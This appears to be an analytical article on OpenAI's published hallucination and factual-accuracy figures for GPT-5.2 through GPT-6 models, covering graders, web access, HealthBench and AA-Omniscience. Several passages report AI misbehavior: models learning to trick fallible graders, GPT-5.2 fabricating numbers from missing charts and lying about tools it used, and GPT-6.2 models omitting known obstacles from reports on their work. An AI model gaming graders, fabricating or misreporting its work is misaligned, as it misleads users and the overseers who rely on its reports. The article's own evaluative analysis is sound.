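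### When the grader comes from the same company

For the GPT-5 system card, o3 graded only OpenAI models, including itself. The grader in the GPT-5.4 test was probably also an OpenAI model.

A grader's general preference for OpenAI's models would matter a great deal in a comparison with Claude or Gemini, but much less here, because GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would both benefit. The 33% and 18% figures would be biased only if the grader favored one of the two, most likely the one it resembled more.

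One way this could happen is if the grader had learned some of the same false information as GPT-5.4. It might then accept a wrong date, for example, without looking hard for evidence. Suppose both models have a true error rate of 6%, and the grader misses 20% of GPT-5.2's false claims but 30% of GPT-5.4's. The measured rates would be 4.8% and 4.2%, an apparent reduction of 12.5%. Web searches should limit this problem, since the grader doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

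It is harder to rule out that OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 against a grader similar to the one in the test. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-5 system card that models may learn to "trick" fallible graders when doing so earns a reward. If OpenAI rewarded GPT-5.4 for passing such a grader, some of the measured improvement could come from errors the grader misses rather than fewer errors.

Direct evidence of favoritism is weak, at least for short answers. In the check with 400 answers, Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no sign of favoring its own. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared graders from two companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, which agreed on 98.2% of 4,160 answers to factual questions. Graders have more room for judgment when answers are long and there is no reference answer, so these results may not apply to OpenAI's test.

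A second grader from another company would help show whether the choice of grader affected the result. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) used one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic to score the same answers, and compared both with two people working independently. The AI graders agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other, although the Anthropic model refused to score 12 of the sampled answers. OpenAI could publish similar agreement figures for its flagged prompts without releasing any conversations.

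## The same kind of test on other OpenAI models

OpenAI has published results on flagged conversations for several other models, and GPT-5.4's 33% is in the middle of the range. The table also covers high-stakes prompts, which are difficult questions about medicine, law and finance. Instant models are the quick chat models, and Sol and the smaller Luna are versions of GPT-5.6.

| Model and date (2026) | Compared with | Fewer errors on flagged conversations | Fewer errors on high-stakes prompts |
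| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March | "prior models" | 22.5% with web access, 9.6% without | 26.8% with web access, 19.7% without |
| GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.2 | 33% (claims), 18% (answers) | None published |
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | 23% (claims), 3% (answers) | None published |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% (claims) | 52.5% (claims) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | "slightly fewer" | None published |
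| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 60% | About 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | About 30% | Over 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | "substantially fewer" | None published |

Each percentage has a different baseline, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol made only slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5, a reasoning model. In August, an updated Sol made about 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, a quick model. The update and the test settings may account for some of the difference, but GPT-5.5 Instant probably also made many more errors than GPT-5.5.

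### How much web access matters

OpenAI didn't name the baseline for GPT-5.3 Instant, but it was probably GPT-5.2 Instant, since the example answers in the launch post all come from those two models. OpenAI also didn't say whether the percentages refer to claims or to full answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on hallucinations that would clear this up.

Web access more than doubled the improvement on flagged conversations, from 9.6% to 22.5%. On high-stakes prompts, it raised the improvement by only about a third.

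Part of the reason may be that GPT-5.3 Instant makes better use of what it finds online. In one example from OpenAI, the models were asked about the biggest signing of baseball's 2025–26 offseason. GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto's, which was from the previous offseason, while GPT-5.3 Instant correctly named Kyle Tucker's. A model without web access is unlikely to get such a question right if the event happened after its training.

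The difference between the two reductions may also be partly arithmetic. If web access lowers the starting error rate, a similar absolute reduction becomes a larger relative one. Suppose that 12% of the older model's claims are false without web access and 6% are false with it. Reductions of 9.6% and 22.5% would bring those rates down to about 10.8% and 4.7%, which are drops of about 1.2 and 1.4 percentage points.

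OpenAI probably gave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 web access in their test, as it had for GPT-5.2's headline accuracy result in December. If web access mattered as much for GPT-5.4 as it did for GPT-5.3 Instant, the 33% improvement would shrink without it to about 14%, based on the flagged conversations, or about 24%, based on the high-stakes prompts. These estimates are rough because a quick chat model may not be a good guide to a reasoning model, but developers who run GPT-5.4 without a search tool will probably see an improvement smaller than 33%.

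If OpenAI measured the 33% without web access, the ratio from flagged conversations would imply a 77% reduction with web access. That would be larger than any result in the table, which is another reason to think web access was on.

A model that hallucinates less doesn't always give better answers overall. In OpenAI's card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 54.1% on HealthBench, slightly below GPT-5.2 Instant's 55.4%, even though it hallucinated less on the high-stakes prompts, which include medical ones. HealthBench also measures judgment, and GPT-5.3 Instant was better at hedging when the uncertainty couldn't be resolved but worse at asking for context before referring someone to care.

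### What "23% more likely to be factually correct" means

GPT-5.5 is the only model in the table with GPT-5.4 as its baseline. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" and that its answers contained an error 3% less often.

Read literally, the first figure means that the share of correct claims rose by 23%. Since that share can't exceed 100%, at most 81% of GPT-5.4's claims could have been correct (100 / 1.23 = 81.3), so at least 19% must have been false. At that limit, GPT-5.5 would have made no false claims, which is impossible if the share of its answers with an error was only 3% lower.

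The literal reading is possible with a higher starting rate, but still strained. If 30% of GPT-5.4's claims were false, a 23% increase in the share of correct claims would raise it from 70% to 86.1%. The share of false claims would then fall to 13.9%, a reduction of 54%. For the share of answers with errors to fall by only 3%, GPT-5.5 would have needed to make about twice as many claims per answer, or about half as many false claims in each answer with errors.

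The likelier meaning is that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% less likely to be false, which is how OpenAI had worded the GPT-5.4 result seven weeks earlier. (The two readings give the same result only if half of GPT-5.4's claims were false.)

### What GPT-5.5's gap suggests about GPT-5.4's

OpenAI attributed the gap between 23% and 3% to GPT-5.5 making more factual claims per answer. For this to explain the whole gap, GPT-5.5 would have needed to make about 26% more claims per answer than GPT-5.4 (0.97 / 0.77 = 1.26). Its average answer would then have contained only 3% fewer false claims than GPT-5.4's.

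Answer lengths in the GPT-5.5 card partly support this explanation. GPT-5.5's answers were 2% longer than GPT-5.4's on HealthBench and 15% longer on HealthBench Professional, a version based on clinicians' use of chatbots. If the number of claims also rose by 15%, the average answer would have contained about 11% fewer false claims, and the average answer with an error about 9% fewer. More claims would then explain only some of the gap. However, the flagged conversations may differ from health questions, and a model can fit more claims into the same number of characters.

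For GPT-5.4, the corresponding increase over GPT-5.2 is about 22%. If extra claims fully explained both gaps, GPT-5.5 would make about 54% more claims per answer than GPT-5.2. That seems unlikely, because GPT-5.5's answers were 13% shorter than GPT-5.2's on HealthBench and 12% longer on HealthBench Professional. So at least one of the gaps probably has another cause as well, such as fewer false claims in each cluster of errors.

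GPT-5.4's 18% reduction is also much easier to distinguish from chance than GPT-5.5's 3%. If half of the older model's answers contained an error in each test, an 18% reduction would be nine percentage points, which would exceed the 95% margin of error with about 240 answers from each model. A 3% reduction would be 1.5 points and would need about 8,500 answers from each. Both sample sizes are calculated as if the answers were independent. GPT-5.5 may have been no better than GPT-5.4 at producing answers free of errors.

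### Whether flagged conversations exaggerate the gains

Testing a newer model on prompts where an older model failed can exaggerate the newer model's improvement. If this selection bias were large, OpenAI's results should show larger improvements on flagged conversations than on other kinds of prompts.

Factual errors generally fell less on flagged conversations than on high-stakes prompts. OpenAI's launch post *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports a reduction of 37.3% on flagged conversations and 52.5% on high-stakes prompts. GPT-5.3 Instant also improved more on high-stakes prompts, with and without web access.

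The August results are a better check because they include more typical conversations. OpenAI tested the updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna on three sets of prompts:

- "factuality-heavy" prompts, which represent ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts
- conversations that users had flagged for factual errors
- high-stakes prompts

Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three. Luna's were over 60% lower on the high-stakes prompts and roughly 30% lower on both the flagged conversations and the factuality-heavy ones.

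This is some evidence that GPT-5.4's 33% isn't mainly due to selection, but it is weak because OpenAI rounded the August figures and the size of the bias depends on which model's answers users had flagged. By August the flagged conversations could have come from many older models. In March a larger share could have come from GPT-5.2, the baseline for GPT-5.4.

OpenAI selected all three sets to be difficult and cautioned that the results don't reflect average use of ChatGPT, so it doesn't follow that GPT-5.4 made 33% fewer errors in everyday use. Even the factuality-heavy set leaves out conversations with few facts to get wrong.

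A doctor or lawyer deciding whether to switch models may care more about the high-stakes results, but OpenAI published none for GPT-5.4. The other models all improved at least about as much on high-stakes prompts as on flagged conversations, so GPT-5.4 may have too, but those comparisons were all with quick chat models.

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made "fewer hallucinated claims", but it also promised more concise answers, so the drop may only reflect fewer claims overall. On HealthBench, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 11% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's, so at least on health questions there is no sign that shorter answers produced the improvement.

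### The later models

OpenAI published less precise results for its later flagship models. In the July card for GPT-5.6, it still reported on the share of answers with any error, but replaced the claim-level error rate with the share of answers that repeated the error a user had reported. It described the changes in these rates in words and a chart, but gave no percentages in the text. It also found that larger models tended to make fewer factual errors than smaller ones.

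OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the same two measures. Astra made "substantially fewer" factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat reported errors. The improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings.

This matters for GPT-5.4 because the reasoning effort used in its test is unreported. If OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 at their highest settings, and the two models differed in the way Astra and Sol did, people using lower settings may have seen an improvement of more than 33%. One pair of later models is weak evidence for that, but it shows that a single percentage can hide differences between settings.

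OpenAI was still using the test in October. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, both have a section on flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed in November. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) went through the seven highlights at the start of that card, none of which concerns factual errors. The closest is that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

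### Multiplying the gains across releases

It is tempting to combine the results for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to estimate the improvement since GPT-5.2. Relative reductions multiply rather than add, because the second one applies to what is left after the first:

combined reduction = 1 − (1 − first reduction) × (1 − second reduction)

This gives about 48% for claims (1 − 0.67 × 0.77) and about 20% for full answers (1 − 0.82 × 0.97). Both figures are valid only if the prompts, grader and settings stayed the same and GPT-5.4 behaved the same way in both tests.

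New prompts alone could make the estimate wrong. Suppose that the share of false claims fell from 15% for GPT-5.2 to 10% for GPT-5.4 on the March prompts. In April, OpenAI might have added conversations that users had flagged on GPT-5.4, raising its rate to 13%, while GPT-5.5 had a rate of 10% on the same prompts. Applying the same proportional reduction to GPT-5.4's March rate predicts a rate of 7.7% for GPT-5.5 on the March prompts. But if its actual rate on those prompts were 9%, the improvement since GPT-5.2 would be 40% instead of 49%.

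OpenAI hasn't published a direct comparison of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on flagged conversations, but its safety results show how badly multiplication can fail. In one test, a simulated user has a long conversation with the model, and a grader checks whether the model's messages break OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance. The April card and the July card give these rates of rule-breaking messages:

| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
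| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April card | 1.5% | 1.9% | Not yet released |
| July card | 1.5% | 8.5% | 4.7% |

In the July card's direct comparison, Sol broke the rules about three times as often as GPT-5.4. Multiplying the April change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 by the July change from GPT-5.5 to Sol would wrongly suggest that Sol broke them about 30% less often, because GPT-5.5's rate was more than four times as high in July as in April.

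GPT-5.4, which links the two accuracy results, may also have changed. Its average HealthBench answer was 31% shorter in the April card than in the March card, while GPT-5.2's barely changed. OpenAI's update to HealthBench or a newer version of GPT-5.4 could explain this. If GPT-5.4 also wrote shorter answers to the flagged prompts in April, it probably made fewer claims in each. GPT-5.5 would then have been compared with GPT-5.4 answers that had fewer chances to contain an error, and the 18% and 3% reductions could not be combined.

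## What the GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 system cards report about factual errors

The GPT-5.2 system card reports error rates on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, but the GPT-5.4 card does not. With web access, about 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were false and about 6% of its answers contained a major error. Nobody has shown how much lower GPT-5.4's rates are in everyday use. The GPT-5.4 card includes tests of health conversations and deception, which overlap with factual accuracy, but neither test is enough to determine the difference.

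### GPT-5.2 on ordinary prompts

For the representative-prompt test, OpenAI chose prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations and had an AI grader look for errors in the answers. OpenAI presented the error rates in charts. The values below come from Lyubimova's article on the news site AIgazine and Techboyis' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2, claiming it hallucinates less* (2025), a repost of a Mashable article. All three models are Thinking versions.

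| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims, with web access | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answers with a major error, with web access | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Answers with a major error, without web access | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

The last row almost certainly shows the share of answers with errors. According to OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.2, 87.3% of GPT-5.1's answers without search were free of errors, and the remaining 12.7% matches the figure in that row exactly. Techboyis calls the numbers average hallucination rates, which sounds like a share of claims.

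Web access mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5 with web access gave fewer bad answers (7.3%) than GPT-5.2 without it (10.9%). OpenAI pointed out in the GPT-5 card that ChatGPT has browsing on by default, but many API queries don't use it. The 10.9% figure is more relevant for developers who run GPT-5.2 without a search tool.

With web access, GPT-5.2 gave bad answers 5.8% of the time, which is 34% less often than GPT-5.1 (8.8%) but only 21% less often than GPT-5 (7.3%). In the card, OpenAI cautiously described GPT-5.2 as "on par with (or slightly better)" than its predecessors. If OpenAI used thousands of prompts, as Lyubimova reported, the drop from GPT-5.1's rate is unlikely to be due to chance. About 580 answers from each model would be enough for that drop to exceed its 95% margin of error, while the smaller drop from GPT-5's rate would require about 2,100 from each.

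The two rates for GPT-5.2 with web access also imply that its average answer contained at least seven claims. Every answer with a major error contains at least one false claim, so there were at least 5.8 false claims per 100 answers, and false claims made up only 0.8% of all claims.

OpenAI used a language model to pick out the prompts in the five subject areas where GPT-5.2, with web access, had under 1% false claims:

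- business and marketing research
- finance and tax
- law and regulation
- reviewing and developing academic essays
- current events and news

A rate just under 1% is low, but a research memo with 100 claims would still contain about one false claim on average.

### The 30% in GPT-5.2's launch post

OpenAI wrote in its GPT-5.2 launch post that answers with errors were 30% less common for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5.1. This figure appears to come from the same test as the one in the card. The post's appendix gives the share of answers without errors, and subtracting those shares from 100% gives the same error rates for GPT-5.1 as the card. The rates for GPT-5.2 differ slightly, although OpenAI published the post and the card on the same day.

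| Answers with an error | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Relative reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With web access, launch post | 8.8% | 6.1% | 31% |
| With web access, card | 8.8% | 5.8% | 34% |
| Without web access, launch post | 12.7% | 12.0% | 6% |
| Without web access, card | 12.7% | 10.9% | 14% |

OpenAI didn't explain the difference. It may have tested GPT-5.2 twice, or tested two slightly different versions. The rates differ by about one percentage point at most, but that more than doubles the relative reduction without web access. GPT-5.4's 18% could change just as much if the test were repeated, but OpenAI published no second result to compare it with.

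In both documents, GPT-5.2 improved much more with web access than without it, as GPT-5.3 Instant later did. GPT-5.4 may well follow the same pattern.

For GPT-5.1, the card's share of answers with a major error matches the launch post's share with "errors", which also suggests that OpenAI used "errors" loosely to mean major errors. In the GPT-5.4 announcement, "any errors" may also mean only major ones.

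For the launch post's result, OpenAI ran both models at their maximum reasoning effort, which was xhigh for GPT-5.2 and high for GPT-5.1. Some of the 30% improvement may therefore come from longer reasoning, and people who used GPT-5.2 at lower settings may have seen less improvement. OpenAI also warned in a footnote that its AI graders can make mistakes.

### Why GPT-5 has different rates in two cards

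The rates in the GPT-5.2 card can be compared with each other but not with those in older cards. In August 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on prompts resembling ordinary ChatGPT use, also with web access, and got very different results.

| GPT-5's reasoning version, with web access | August 2025 card | December 2025 card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims | 4.5% | 1.1% |
| Answers with a major error | 4.8% | 7.3% |

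GPT-5's share of false claims fell by three quarters, while its share of bad answers rose by half. OpenAI tests the latest versions of its older models, so the GPT-5 it tested in December may have differed from the one it released in August. But a more accurate model or easier prompts should have lowered both rates, so neither can explain both changes.

A change in how the grader counted errors is a better explanation. In August, OpenAI counted a claim as false if it had a minor or major error, but counted an answer as bad only if it had a major one. Based on OpenAI's chart of those results, GPT-5's average answer had about 7.5 claims, of which 0.34 were false. If all the false claims had been in the 4.8% of answers with a major error, those answers would have averaged about seven false claims each, nearly as many as an average answer's total claims. It is much more likely that most of the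 false claims were minor errors in other answers.

At 7.5 claims per answer, December's claim-level error rate of 1.1% would mean 8.3 false claims per 100 answers. At least 7.3 of those would be major errors, because 7.3 of every 100 answers contained one, so there would be at most about one minor error per 100 answers. The December grader therefore either did not count most minor errors or split answers into many more claims. At 30 claims per answer, for example, each answer would contain an average of 0.33 false claims, about as many as in August.

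Either change would lower the claim-level rate without making the answers more accurate, but neither would explain why more answers had a major error. Harder prompts could have caused that, as could a grader that found more errors or classified more of them as major. OpenAI hasn't explained any of these differences.

The August results showed that the measured error rate depends heavily on the prompts and grader. For GPT-5's reasoning version, 4.5% of claims were false on ChatGPT prompts, but only 0.7% to 1.0% were false on the three sets of public prompts in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. Those sets came from LongFact and FActScore, and OpenAI graded the answers with the two-stage o3 method.

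Comparing the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 system cards directly overstates OpenAI's progress on false claims. The reported rate fell from 4.5% for GPT-5 in August to 0.8% for GPT-5.2 in December, an apparent reduction of 82%. When OpenAI tested both models together in December, the reduction was 27%.

### No representative-prompt result for GPT-5.4

The GPT-5.2 card has separate sections on hallucinations, health and deception. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI kept the health section, moved deception into a new section on representative prompts, and left out hallucinations. The hallucination section returned in the GPT-5.5 card, but it covers only conversations that users had flagged.

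OpenAI gave no reason for the omission. It could have run its fact-checking grader on the answers that GPT-5.4 rewrote for the safety check, because they came from conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.2 use.

The following table shows what GPT-5.4's error rates would be if its 33% and 18% improvements on flagged prompts also applied to ordinary ones.

| | GPT-5.2, as reported | GPT-5.4, hypothetical |
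| --- | --- | --- |
| False claims, with web access | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Answers with a major error, with web access | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Answers with a major error, without web access | 10.9% | 8.9% |

Someone who gets 300 answers a month from a model with web access would receive about 14 with a major error instead of 17. That would be a useful improvement, but they would still need to check anything important.

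The real improvement could be smaller or larger. Ordinary prompts are easier than flagged ones, and GPT-5.4 may be no better than GPT-5.2 at avoiding the kinds of errors that remain on them. Or it may be especially good at avoiding errors on easier prompts. OpenAI would need about 3,500 answers from each model to distinguish an error rate of 4.8% from one of 5.8%, which should be easy given how many people use ChatGPT.

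### Health conversations

The GPT-5.4 card includes results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with members of the public or health professionals. Each conversation has its own rubric, a list of criteria for earning points.

These rubrics measure more than factual accuracy. If a parent asks how much ibuprofen to give a child with a fever, a rubric might award points for a correct dose, but also for asking about the child's age and weight or explaining when to see a doctor. An answer with no false claims could therefore still get a low score.

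OpenAI tested both models for the GPT-5.4 card in March and again for the GPT-5.5 card in April, when it began adjusting scores for answer length. Hard contains more difficult conversations, and Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

| | GPT-5.2, March | GPT-5.4, March | GPT-5.2, April (adjusted) | GPT-5.4, April (adjusted) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 63.3 | 62.6 | 56.8 | 54.0 |
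| HealthBench Hard | 42.0 | 40.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.5 | 96.6 | 94.4 | 96.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | Not reported | Not reported | 45.9 | 48.1 |
| Average HealthBench answer, in characters | 2,676 | 3,311 | 2,645 | 2,275 |

In March, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard and slightly higher on HealthBench Consensus. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less context, which was its main weakness when information was missing. When it had enough context, its answers were more precise. It was also better at asking questions before referring someone to care.

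A model that answers without getting missing information has to guess or give general advice, which may be wrong for the user even if it is usually right. For example, the usual adult dose of ibuprofen can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease. A grader that checks the dose online could mark it correct, especially if the user never mentioned the disease. GPT-5.4 could therefore make fewer factual errors than GPT-5.2 and still give some people worse advice.

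The length adjustment matters because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI ran several of its models at different levels of verbosity to measure how scores rose with length. On HealthBench, it deducted 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and gave shorter answers a corresponding bonus. The deduction was larger on HealthBench Hard (3.92 points) and smaller on Professional (1.47) and Consensus (0.20).

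GPT-5.4's longer answers probably raised its March HealthBench score enough to obscure most of its decline from GPT-5.2. The March scores differed by 0.7 points, but applying April's deduction for length gives about 59.3 for GPT-5.2 and 54.8 for GPT-5.4, a gap of 4.5 points. This calculation is rough because OpenAI had also updated its implementation of the test by April.

In the April run, GPT-5.4 scored 55.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 60.7. GPT-5.4's answers were shorter, so adjusting for length narrowed the gap from 5.0 points to 2.8. Both runs suggest that GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 on HealthBench for a given answer length.

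GPT-5.4 did better on HealthBench Professional, where the two models' answers were about equally long. One possible reason is that clinicians include more of the relevant details in their questions, so a model loses fewer points by not asking for them.

These scores neither support nor contradict the 33% figure. OpenAI didn't report separate scores for the criteria on factual accuracy, so GPT-5.4 may have made fewer false claims in these conversations while losing points for other reasons.

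### Deception and fabricated facts

OpenAI's deception tests cover factual errors only when the answer misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. If a model gives the wrong year for the start of construction on the Forth Bridge and nothing in its reasoning suggests doubt, that is a factual error but not deception. It would also be deception if the model described the year as a guess in its reasoning but presented it as fact in its answer.

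For the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI had automatic monitors read the model's reasoning in a large sample of pre-release conversations. The monitors found deception 1.6% of the time, compared with 7.7% for GPT-5.1. Deception here includes fabricated facts and citations, but also other behavior such as lying about which tools the model had used.

Most of GPT-5.2's major factual errors were probably not deceptive. Monitors flagged 1.6% of answers as deceptive, while 5.8% of answers in a different sample contained major factual errors. Even if every deceptive answer had contained a major error, deception would account for only a little over a quarter of the answers with major errors. This comparison is rough because the samples differ and the monitors may have missed some deception.

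GPT-5.2 was much more likely than GPT-5.1 to invent an answer when it lacked the material it needed. In one test, OpenAI asked questions about scientific charts but removed the charts:

- When the prompt demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, GPT-5.2 had a deception rate of 88.8%, against 34.3% for GPT-5.1.
- When the format was more flexible, the rates were 54% and 34.1%.

OpenAI said GPT-5.2 had prioritized the format instructions over abstaining. That can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 also did worse with a flexible format. In August, OpenAI had reported a rate of only 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version on a similar test, after training it to admit when it couldn't complete a task. The details of the test may have changed since then.

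A model that gives a number from a missing chart has clearly hallucinated, but an AI grader that searches the web may be unable to refute the number. A test of claims that can be checked online could therefore miss this weakness. The GPT-5.4 card includes no missing-chart result, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.4 does better than GPT-5.2.

OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write new answers to ordinary GPT-5.2 conversations and measured deception in those answers. It showed the rates in a chart and used them mainly to check for large increases in bad behavior. It concluded that GPT-5.4 was unlikely to cause very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior. This suggests that deception did not rise sharply, but the method is too imprecise to confirm that false claims fell by a third.

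OpenAI ran the same kind of test for GPT-5.5 in April, using conversations from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4, possibly because de-identification caused false alarms. OpenAI said it would investigate.

The rates of deception also changed when OpenAI had GPT-5.4 write new answers to its own conversations. In the GPT-5.4 card's table on disallowed content, OpenAI compared GPT-5.2's original answers with GPT-5.4's new ones and did not include new answers from GPT-5.2. If it measured deception the same way, part of any difference in fabricated facts between the two models could come from having GPT-5.4 write new answers.

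If the rise in GPT-5.5's fabricated facts was real, a model can improve on flagged conversations while fabricating more in ordinary ones, and the same could have happened with GPT-5.4. If false alarms caused the rise, OpenAI's deception tests don't reliably measure how often either model fabricates facts.

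## The AA-Omniscience test of knowledge and guessing

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models independently of their developers. GPT-5.4 answered 50.0% of the test's questions correctly, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.2. But when GPT-5.4 didn't answer correctly, it was more likely than GPT-5.2 to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

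### Questions, grading and scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. An AI agent writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or removes any that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, it narrowed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to a Privy Council case from 2020, so that only one answer would be right.

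The models have no web access and must answer from memory. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then compares each answer with the correct one. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the grader treats possible answers as follows:

- "24.8" is correct.
- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not precise enough.
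- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain" is an abstention.

Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did, including GPT-5.

The test has three main measures. If c is the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a abstentions, then:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

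index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. It is easy to misread because it leaves out the correct answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets nine wrong and abstains on one has a hallucination rate of 90%, although it answered only 9% of the questions wrongly.

In the index, each wrong answer cancels out a correct one, and abstentions and partial answers count as zero, so a score of 0 means a model gave as many wrong answers as correct ones. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above 0.

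### What changed from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4

The figures for GPT-5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard as it stood just before GPT-5.4's release. The exact figures for GPT-5.4 come from a third-party copy of the leaderboard. Mordi's *OpenAI GPT-5.4 Shows 50% Knowledge Accuracy but 89% Hallucination Rate* reports roughly the same values, read off Artificial Analysis' charts. Both models ran at xhigh, their highest reasoning effort.

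| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, per 100 questions | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| Wrong, per 100 questions | 44.8 | 44.3 |
| Abstained or partially correct, per 100 questions | 11.4 | 5.7 |
| Hallucination rate | 79.7% | 88.6% |
| Index | −1.0 | 5.7 |
| Wrong answers as a share of correct and wrong ones | 50.6% | 47.0% |

The number of wrong answers can be calculated from the first two measures. Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.2 failed to give the correct answer to 56.2, and it gave a wrong answer to 79.7% of those, or 44.8. GPT-5.4 failed to give the correct answer to 50.0, and it gave a wrong answer to 88.6% of those, or 44.3.

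GPT-5.4 gave about six more correct answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.2 and almost the same number of wrong ones. Abstentions and partial answers together fell by about six per 100. When GPT-5.4 gave a definite answer, it was wrong 47% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.2, a relative reduction of 7%.

With 6,000 questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy is under two points. The six-point gain is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but the half-point drop in wrong answers could easily be. Newer training data can't explain much of the gain, because fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information that first became public in 2025.

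It is less clear that GPT-5.4 had become more willing to guess. The totals are consistent with two very different cases:

- GPT-5.4 had learned the answers to half of the questions on which GPT-5.2 abstained or was partially correct, and it kept giving wrong answers to nearly all the questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong. Its willingness to guess hadn't changed.
- All the new correct answers replaced wrong ones, and GPT-5.4 also gave wrong answers to half of the questions on which GPT-5.2 abstained or was partially correct.

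The truth is probably in between. A model usually has some relevant knowledge when it attempts an answer, so it would be odd if nearly all the gains came on questions that GPT-5.2 had declined. If GPT-5.4 had learned the same proportion of the questions GPT-5.2 declined and the ones it got wrong, it would have had about 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. The other four or so wrong answers would be extra guesses.

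Developers could check this themselves by seeing how GPT-5.4 responds to the questions that GPT-5.2 declines to answer. Artificial Analysis has published 600 of the questions, and both models are still available through the API.

### Why one commentary gave an index of 10

Mowshowitz's commentary on the launch, *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, gave GPT-5.4's index as 10 instead of 5.7. The lower figure is almost certainly right, at least for the results Artificial Analysis settled on, because with an accuracy of 50%, an index of 10 would require a hallucination rate of 80%, and the charts show 89%.

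Artificial Analysis' own later results also point to an index near 6 for GPT-5.4. *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 gained 14 points over GPT-5.4 at xhigh, and the April version of the *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave GPT-5.5 an index of 20.

Random variation is an unlikely reason for the difference. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, the standard deviation of the index was at most half a point. There are two better explanations, neither of them confirmed:

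- The 10 may belong to GPT-5.3-Codex, the coding model from February. Its accuracy of 51.8% and hallucination rate of 86.9% work out to an index of 9.9.
- Artificial Analysis may have revised an early score. In December, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* gave GPT-5.1 an index of 2 at high effort, but the leaderboard figures from just before GPT-5.4's release work out to 5.6.

### More reasoning, more guessing

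Reasoning effort made a bigger difference to GPT-5.2's hallucination rate than the change to GPT-5.4 did. These figures are from the same leaderboard as GPT-5.2's results above:

| GPT-5.2 | Correct, per 100 | Wrong, per 100 | Abstained or partial, per 100 | Hallucination rate | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | 29.3 | 43.0 | 27.7 | 60.8% | −13.7 |
| Medium effort | 37.7 | 37.7 | 24.6 | 60.6% | 0.0 |
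| Xhigh effort | 43.8 | 44.8 | 11.4 | 79.7% | −1.0 |

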